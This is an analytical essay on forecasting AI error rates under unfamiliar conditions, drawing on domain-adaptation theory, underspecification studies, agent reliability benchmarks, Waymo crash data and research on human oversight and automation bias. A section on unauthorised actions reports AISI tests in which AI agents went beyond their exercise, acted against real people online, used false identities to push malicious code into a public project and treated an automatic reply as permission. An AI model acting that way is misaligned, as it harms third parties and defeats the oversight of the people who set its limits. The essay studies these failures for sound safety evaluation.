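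That is often a fair assumption. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter moved to a new user, who gets different email but mostly agrees with other people about what spam is. But suppose the company decides that requests for payment plans, which make up a fifth of its letters in both years, no longer count as billing complaints. Every classifier that treats such a letter the same way in both years gets it wrong in one of them, so $\lambda$ is at least 20%. The divergence could still be zero, because the letters look the same as before.

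The bound is useful for working out what the tester would have to know, but it isn't a practical way to predict an error rate. Its correction for sample size is $4\sqrt{(2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta))/m}$, where $m$ is the number of letters from each year, $d$ measures the complexity of $\mathcal H$ and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With 10,000 letters from each year, 95% confidence and a very simple set of classifiers ($d=10$), the correction adds 57 percentage points. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that later results usually keep the same general form, whatever the learning algorithm. Methods that predict errors from unlabelled cases have to make some assumption in place of the missing labels.

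### How much the unknown part matters

Even if the company knows nothing about how the assistant handles novel letters, it can put limits on the overall error rate. Suppose that 98% of letters are familiar, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 2% are novel, with an unknown error rate $u$. The overall rate is

$$0.98\times0.5\%+0.02\times u .$$

The overall error rate is 0.49% if the assistant gets every novel letter right and 2.49% if it gets every one wrong. If novel letters rise to 10% of the total, the range becomes 0.45% to 10.45%. The width of the range equals the share of novel letters, so marking more familiar letters doesn't narrow it.

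Whether the company needs to know $u$, the error rate on novel letters, depends on how many errors it can tolerate overall. If it can tolerate 3%, it doesn't need to know $u$ while novel letters stay at 2% of the total. If it can accept only 1%, $u$ must be below 25.5% when novel letters make up 2% of the total, and below 5.5% when they make up 10%. This weakens the argument that unstructured input prevents anyone from designing adequate controls, since ignorance about 2% of cases may not matter if each error does little harm. But the share of novel letters is also a forecast, and it may jump after a storm or a price rise, when mistakes would do the most harm.

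Labeling even a few novel letters can narrow the range considerably. If clerks check 30 novel letters drawn at random and find no errors, the rule of three puts $u$ below about 10%. With a tenth of letters novel, the top of the range falls from 10.45% to about 1.45%. But the company has to wait for novel letters to arrive, and the result applies only to the kinds that have arrived so far.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

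D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a model with a better test score often isn't a safer choice for unfamiliar cases. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test cases like the training data. Developers get one of these models more or less by accident, and they can't tell from the test whether it works elsewhere.

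Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, so data from the first weeks can be used to estimate only this difference. As an illustration, $\beta=0.5$ with $D=4$ and $\beta=0.3$ with $D=20$ both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day and fit the early data equally well, so a forecaster could not use those data to choose between them. Yet the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% in the first case and 53% in the second.

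D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard program for recognising objects in photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

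They found something similar in a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions performed similarly on pictures from the cameras used in training, but their performance varied more on pictures from a new type of camera. Two of the versions were also about equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, meaning their stated probabilities matched the real frequencies to a similar degree, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

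Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a larger gap in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted the same speech model six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used for training, the share of words the six versions got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the version with the best LibriSpeech score performed worst.

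Some failures come from the training data and affect every copy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. Any model trained on those pictures would tend to use the ink. Underspecification is a separate problem, in which copies trained on the same data can have different faults. If the assistant's supplier sends a retrained version with the same score on last year's letters, the company can't assume that it will handle unfamiliar letters as the old version did. Ben-David's bound doesn't distinguish the two versions either, since it gives the same limit for any two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ with equal error on the old cases.

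### Unknown rates and unknown types

The company may not know how often the assistant errs, and it may also fail to recognise what an error would be. If it knows the type of error but not the rate, it can still check for that error. Suppose it fears that the assistant will promise refunds that the rules forbid. Even if it has no idea how often this will happen with letters about the new tariff, it can search every draft for offers of money and hold back the ones that break the rules.

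Suppose a man writes about a joint account, and the draft reply mentions the new address of his wife, who has left him. If nobody thought of this danger, the clerks may check the tariff, the sums and the tone, and pass the draft. They then record a loss of 0 instead of 1, and no weighting of their marks will correct that. The range of 0.49% to 2.49% covers such errors on novel letters, because its upper end assumes that every one of those letters is a failure. It doesn't cover them on familiar letters, where the 0.5% is too low if the clerks have been passing bad drafts. The range also counts all errors equally, although one disclosed address could do more harm than a thousand wrong refunds.

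Kroll and Berzins say that a program that sorts objects into $n$ categories must fail on an object of any other kind, unless one of its categories is "none of the above" and its method properly supports that answer. Even then, they say, the reliability of the answer "unknown" is hard to establish. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* similarly distinguishes uncertainty that statistics can represent, which AI systems normally handle, from risks that people can't imagine.

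Many unlisted errors could have been foreseen, though, if different people had written the list. A privacy officer would probably have thought of the address. People also overlook it when a listed type of error happens mainly to one group. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, describes an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to see wheelchair users. Anyone's list would include "misses a person on the track", but the high average accuracy would hide the failure for this group.

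The chapter advises designers to assume that they can't accurately predict how a model's future mistakes will be distributed or how often they will occur. That assumption is prudent when designing safeguards, but too pessimistic as a general claim. A tester can estimate the frequency quite well if the mix of cases is stable, or changes only among kinds of case that she has covered.

### Have large models already seen everything?

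The best objection to this argument is that few cases are novel to a broadly trained model. A large language model is trained on an enormous number of letters, laws, complaints and accounts of bereavement. The company may never have tested the assistant on a letter about a flooded meter cupboard, but the underlying model's training data probably included many texts about floods, meters and angry customers.

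There is some evidence that models depend less on the random seed when they are larger or trained on more data. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, an image model first trained on a much larger collection of pictures than ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies of BiT disagreed about 25% of the images, while two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about 51%. BiT also recognised 55.5% of the heavily pixelated images, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. When Ginjala and colleagues used about twice as much speech, and more varied speech, the seed mattered less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained with different seeds converged on similar predictions late in training, whereas smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal,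 Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs and reported that training generally followed a very consistent course, with a few outliers.

None of these studies found that broad training removes the problem. On images with heavily altered contrast, BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 (46.2% against 9.1%), but its copies varied more in accuracy (a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8), even though they all started from the same pretrained model. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones, and understanding an unusual letter may well depend on a rare word. The models were small or old by current standards (the largest in *PolyPythias* had 410 million parameters), so the results are weak evidence about today's systems in either direction.

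Broad training may well reduce the assistant's errors on unusual letters, but the company's estimate depends on which letters its clerks have marked, not on the model's training data. Even if the model could handle the letter about the flooded meter cupboard perfectly, the company wouldn't know it. Some correct answers also can't be in the training data, such as the terms of a tariff the company introduced last week.

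To answer the argument, a defender of large models would have to show that the models' error rate on tested kinds of letter is a good guide to their error rate on untested kinds. That requires some assumption about how errors vary from one input to another. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) states that nobody can, in general, efficiently estimate an average under a new mix without conditions on either the quantity being averaged or the old and new mixes.

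The company could check the assumption on its own letters by setting aside whole kinds of letter, predicting the assistant's error rate on them from the rest, and then having clerks check its work. If the predictions were consistently close to the error rates the clerks found, even for kinds that first appeared after the model's training ended, the company would have good grounds for extending its estimate to the next unfamiliar kind. A high average score on a large test wouldn't be enough, because familiar letters could account for nearly all of that score.

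## What has been measured when AI systems met unfamiliar conditions?

Researchers checked how well the error rates of image classifiers and hospital software carry over to new conditions years before they did the same for language models and agents.

### Two early results

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that developers long used to compare image-recognition programs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second set of test pictures by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones, although they should have done about equally well on both. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already found drops of 4 to 10 points with a smaller collection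 of pictures.

The newest programs lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had spent years tuning their programs to the old test. The ranking of the programs also stayed almost the same, so the old test could be used to choose the better of two programs, but not to predict its error rate. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the new pictures. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The programs were therefore less fragile than they had first seemed, and a comparable set of test pictures was harder to collect than expected.

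The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff which patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues compared its warnings with what happened to patients at a hospital system that had not helped build it. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The developer had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its warnings were right, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

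Other hospitals got very different results with the same program. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but most warnings were still false and the results still varied considerably between institutions. The researchers advise each hospital to run its own validation. The program's performance varied between hospitals even though its input is mainly structured, consisting of measurements and records in fixed fields.

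### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Developers usually score an agent by the share of tasks it completes, with one attempt at each task in fixed conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) repeated the attempts and changed the conditions. They tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, the airline part of τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight, and it must follow the airline's rules about refunds and identity checks. The electricity company's complaints agent does similar work. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the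 other 24.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off the models' deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it. They also reworded the instructions as hurried customers might type them, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they made tools fail a fifth of the time, or changed the names and date formats in the data the tools returned.

They measured how often repeated runs of a task agreed by

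$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. This outcome consistency is 1 if the agent either always solves or always fails each task, and 0 if it solves every task exactly half the time. Take two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One solves the same 60% of tasks on every attempt, and scores 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, and scores 0.04. The company could find out which letters defeat the first agent and send those to a clerk, but it would have no such way to sort letters for the second. The average error rate is no harder to estimate for one than for the other, provided that the company draws the letters at random.

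The group found low outcome consistency across all the models. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard website publishes detailed results for each model, including *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and equivalent entries for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five runs that the paper describes (for example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs). Assuming three runs, one can estimate how many tasks each model always, sometimes or never solved.

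| Model | Successful runs | Outcome consistency | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

In two years the success rate nearly quadrupled, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score is respectable mostly because the model failed the same tasks every time, so the score is of little use without the success rate. The sample is also small, with only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

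Most of the models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but they differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its original success rate when the customer's request was reworded, which would be a drop from about 60% to 53%. GPT-5.5 lost none of its success rate when requests were reworded, but lost about 8% of it when data formats changed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these changes are only a subset of what agents meet in practice. All of them preserve the meaning of the task, whereas the electricity company is worried about letters in which one remark changes the right answer.

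Newer models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. A language model acting as a judge found violations in about 64% of cases for Claude 3 Haiku and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. GPT-5.5's remaining errors could still be expensive, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail. That would support the argument about unstructured input, but the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, tools and scoring, and the researchers don't claim to have separated these causes. They also tested each model with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools,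 and another scaffold might give different results.

Unlike the image classifiers, agents can change rank from one test to the next. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that their ranking can depend on the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software environment and the judge. A company that chooses an agent from a public ranking may therefore get the wrong one for its own letters.

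### What an 80% success rate costs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, mostly in software, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the tasks had to be no longer than 27 minutes, which is less than a tenth as long. Newer models manage longer tasks and METR has since revised the set, so this ratio is now more interesting than the figures themselves.

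METR gets these lengths by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results, with the log-odds of success falling in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The two published points are enough to extend the curve. At 90% it gives

$$289\text{ min}\times\left(\tfrac{27}{289}\right)^{\ln 9/\ln 4}\approx 7\text{ minutes},$$

and at 99% about seven seconds. The last figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement, since nobody can learn much about 99% reliability from a limited number of tasks, most of them far longer than seven seconds. But most companies would want at least 99% from an agent that pays out money, and a headline figure at 50% is a poor guide to whether they can have it.

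### Actions that nobody had authorised

In these tests, researchers counted failures they had defined beforehand. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a failure it had not expected. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them and look for hidden data. Seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations.

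AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity in public versions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within the rules, but other agents broke the rules without that mistake in their instructions. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how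 the agents were allowed to use the internet.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The binomial method used for the invoices would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%, but that interval would mean little here because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI could have listed "acts outside its permitted scope" as an error type years ago, but that entry would have been too coarse to help anyone design controls. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not foreseen that agents would use the access to deceive members of the public, so it had built no monitoring to detect this as it happened. General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic afterwards.

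On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a simulation that tested for a failure it had already seen. The simulation gave models the opportunity to attack software outside the scope of a security test. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

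These attacks touched no live systems, because other AI models simulated the results of the agent's actions. The classifiers were again turned off. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might well have refused. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

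The figures of 8.2% and 29.2% are estimates of $e(x)$ in the error-rate formula, $r=\sum_x p(x)e(x)$, for a few situations that AISI chose or arranged. Nobody knows how often those situations arise among the tasks that people normally give these models, so the figures are not estimates of how often the models do such things in ordinary use. If, for illustration, an agent in ordinary use met a comparable situation once in 100,000 tasks and behaved exactly as GPT-6 Astra did in the simulation, it would complete about three such attacks in a million tasks. But $e(x)$ would also be different because public versions have their filters on, though a situation that AISI never thought to simulate could add to the rate.

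GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on the test. It acted on the live internet without authorisation in about 3% of its runs in July and completed an attack in 6.3% of the later simulations. In another set of AISI security tests, reported by The Decoder, it tried to get round the rules in 12.6% of runs, and the rates for the five models tested ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. The three percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol don't contradict one another, because AISI used different tasks and counted different conduct each time.

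Even the ranking of two models can reverse from one test to another. GPT-6 Astra did far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, but OpenAI found it less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in one of OpenAI's simulations, automated checks raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. To choose the safer model, a buyer would need to know which kind of violation mattered and what tasks the agent would do.

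AISI also acknowledges that its September method depends on past incidents. It says that how to spot failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent open question.

### When performance is better than expected

Models don't always do worse in unfamiliar conditions. AISI spent five months building another simulated company network, Zero Energy, with a security firm's help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate way in, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. In December 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

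This is good evidence for the view that broadly trained models can handle situations their testers have never tried. The models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair tools as they went. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the task was easier because there were no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Also, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, even on this one network.

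AISI's wrong forecast matters more for anticipating errors than the models' success. Even the people who designed the network expected it to hold for much longer. A company that leaves out a control because it thinks its agent can't take some action is relying on the same kind of forecast.

### Waymo's crash rates

Anyone can find out fairly precisely how often Waymo's cars crash, even though the cars take in unstructured street scenes through cameras and other sensors and have no driver at the wheel to approve what they do. This is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can measure an autonomous system's errors in an open environment.

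Waymo's early evidence included few crashes but was already informative. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. They found 0.41 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. That is about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. The 95% interval around three extends to nearly nine, which is still well below 20.

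The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. This was eight times the distance in an earlier study, which let Waymo's researchers divide the crashes into 11 types. They built the human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the places where Waymo operates. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in any crash type.

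Those researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, later reviewed 736 crashes on public roads involving automated cars from several companies. They judged that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

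IIHS's count of 64 crashes is large enough for a useful interval. It is compatible with an underlying average of about 49 to 82, which means a reduction of between 59% and 75% if the human rate is treated as exact. This range accounts only for chance. IIHS had to judge after the fact which crashes were reportable, and the range doesn't include any mistakes in that judgement.

The comparison has other limits. TechSpot notes that the "average" driver in the benchmark may be tired, distracted or drunk, so a car can beat the average without beating a careful driver. Companies also don't have to publish their mileage. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two of Waymo's competitors, but could not calculate crash rates because it had no mileage for either company. Waymo also kept developing its software over the period, so its figures are averages across versions,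 some of which no longer exist.

Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to demonstrate its safety. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of these miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. Waymo's cars operate only in certain areas, but they have met an enormous number of situations there that no engineer listed. Waymo could count crashes without a complete list of possible inputs because it had a clear definition of a crash and drove a great many miles on the same kinds of street.

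Results from one city can be a poor guide to a new one. Streetsblog (2026) reports IIHS's finding that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, and 35% fewer in San Francisco. An analyst who applied the Phoenix figure to San Francisco would have expected 24 Waymo crashes for every 100 by human drivers over the same distance, but there were 65, or 2.7 times as many. Part of the difference between cities may come from inconsistent rules about which crashes people report to the police. Waymo still did better than human drivers in San Francisco, but a forecasting error that large would be a serious problem for anyone setting aside money for claims.

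The company can correct such a forecast fairly quickly once it has cars in the city. IIHS's figures imply that human drivers have about 4 reportable crashes per million miles and Waymo has about 1.3. At that rate, Waymo would expect one or two crashes in its first million miles in a new city, too few to tell whether it was doing better than human drivers there. Over 8.6 million miles, the distance it has driven in Atlanta, it would expect about 11. If it had 11, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate would run from about 0.6 to 2.3 per million miles, well below the human rate.

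How well the old figures predict crashes in the first million miles depends on what is new about the city. Different junctions and local driving habits mostly change how often the cars encounter familiar kinds of situations. The effect of snow is harder to predict because it rarely falls in any of the five places where Waymo has driven its 271 million miles. That record contains almost no evidence about how often the cars would crash on a snow-covered road, and another 100 million miles in Phoenix would not add any.

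## Does a human decision-maker make the errors easier to anticipate?

A clerk who reads every draft before it goes out will catch some of the drafting assistant's errors, so fewer should reach customers. But to predict how many will, the company now needs to know how often the clerk misses an error as well as how often the assistant makes one, and it usually hasn't measured either rate on unfamiliar letters.

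### The joint error rate

Treat the assistant and the clerk as one system whose output is the letter the customer receives. Let $e$ be the share of drafts that contain an error, $m$ the chance that the clerk misses an error, and $f$ the chance that she turns a correct draft into a wrong reply. If she properly corrects every error she notices, the share of wrong replies is

$$r=e\,m+(1-e)\,f.$$

Suppose for now that she never spoils a correct draft, so $f=0$. On routine letters the assistant errs in 1% of drafts and she misses 10% of the errors, which leaves 0.1% of replies wrong. On novel letters it errs in 20% of drafts and she misses 60% of the errors, which leaves 12% wrong. (These numbers are illustrative, like all the company's numbers.) The overall rate depends on how many letters are novel:

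| Share of novel letters | Drafts with an error | Replies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.38% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 2.90% | 1.29% |

The clerk is clearly worth having, since she removes about three quarters of the errors in the first case and more than half in the second. But when novel letters become five times as common, errors in drafts roughly double, while errors in replies nearly quadruple. With these numbers, her review makes the error rate in replies harder to forecast, because that rate depends more on the mix of letters.

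Multiplying averages would hide this. With 2% novel letters, the assistant errs in 1.38% of drafts, and the clerk's chance of missing an error, averaged over all letters, is 11%. The product is 0.15%, less than half the true rate of 0.34%. In general,

$$E[e\,m]=E[e]\,E[m]+\mathrm{Cov}(e,m),$$

and the covariance is positive if the letters that mislead the assistant also tend to mislead the clerk, just as separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs.

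The second term in the formula for $r$ matters most when the assistant rarely errs. Review reduces errors only if $e(1-m)$ is larger than $(1-e)f$, so on routine letters the clerk must spoil fewer than about one correct draft in 110. If the supplier improves the assistant until it errs in only 0.1% of drafts, the limit becomes about one in 1,100. People sometimes wrongly distrust a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm.

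### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as the Patriot crew did when they fired on the Tornado. The clerk would make an error of omission if she ignored a customer's bereavement because the draft didn't mention it, and an error of commission if she sent a refund promise that the rules forbid.

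Expertise doesn't prevent automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A clerk faces a similar difficulty, because a language model can write a wrong reply as fluently as a right one.

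These experiments are evidence that people miss errors, but not that they miss more of them in unfamiliar cases, though there are good reasons to expect that they do. A clerk who has seen hundreds of letters about the standard tariff will notice a wrong price at once, but she has no similar cases to compare with a strange request. She also gets less feedback, since a customer who receives a tactless reply may change supplier without complaining. And if she has three minutes per letter, that may be enough for a routine bill but not for a complicated family dispute.

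A decision-maker's employer can make this worse. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers had the authority to override the result. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If an adviser isn't allowed to correct errors, her $m$ is 100%, even if she notices them.

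The first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, shows that an AI system and the person supervising it can fail at the same time. The driver-assistance system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. His inattention may have done no harm on ordinary stretches of road because the car could handle them. Knowing the technology well might not have helped him. Weeks earlier, Tesla's president had tested Autopilot and admitted that he became so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

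### The ironies of automation

The classic explanation of why people supervise machines badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which predates all of these systems and concerns operators in process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not automate.

Those tasks require skill, but operators lose skill when they don't use it. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become inexperienced at running it, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down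 numbers without noticing what they are.

Her most serious objection is that companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

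At the electricity company, a better assistant could therefore make the clerk worse at catching errors. Suppose the supplier halves the assistant's error rate on routine letters from 1% to 0.5%. If the clerk now sees so few errors that her chance of missing one doubles from 10% to 20%, 0.1% of replies to customers are still wrong. A company that assumed $m$ would stay the same would have expected 0.05%.

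Not all of this applies to letters. Bainbridge's operators watched dials on which nothing happened for hours, whereas the clerk gets a new letter every few minutes. She can also often recognise a bad reply even when she couldn't write a better one as quickly as the assistant. The objection that supervision is impossible applies most strongly where the system is faster or better informed than its reviewer, for instance when a reply depends on a calculation across ten years of meter readings.

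### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. They compared performance using Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g=-0.23$, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

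Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. They included only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI and found the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), which would put the average assisted person at about the 70th percentile of unassisted people if scores follow a bell curve. But the combinations fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

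The shortfall is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers compared the combination in each experiment with whichever partner scored higher, and some of that higher score may have been luck. If the person and the AI were equally good and the experiment had 50 independent scores for each, the higher average would overstate that partner's ability by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That could explain part of a gap of 0.35, but hardly all of it.

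The comparison with the better partner also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

For anticipating errors, the spread of the results matters more than the average. About 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. The experiments covered different tasks, people and systems, and they scored speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The company therefore can't use the average to estimate how often its clerk and assistant will make errors together. It can reasonably infer from the average that a clerk with an assistant will probably do better than a clerk alone, and that it should also test the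 assistant alone before assuming that the clerk's review helps.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

A study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, provides some evidence on lost practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the clinics used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

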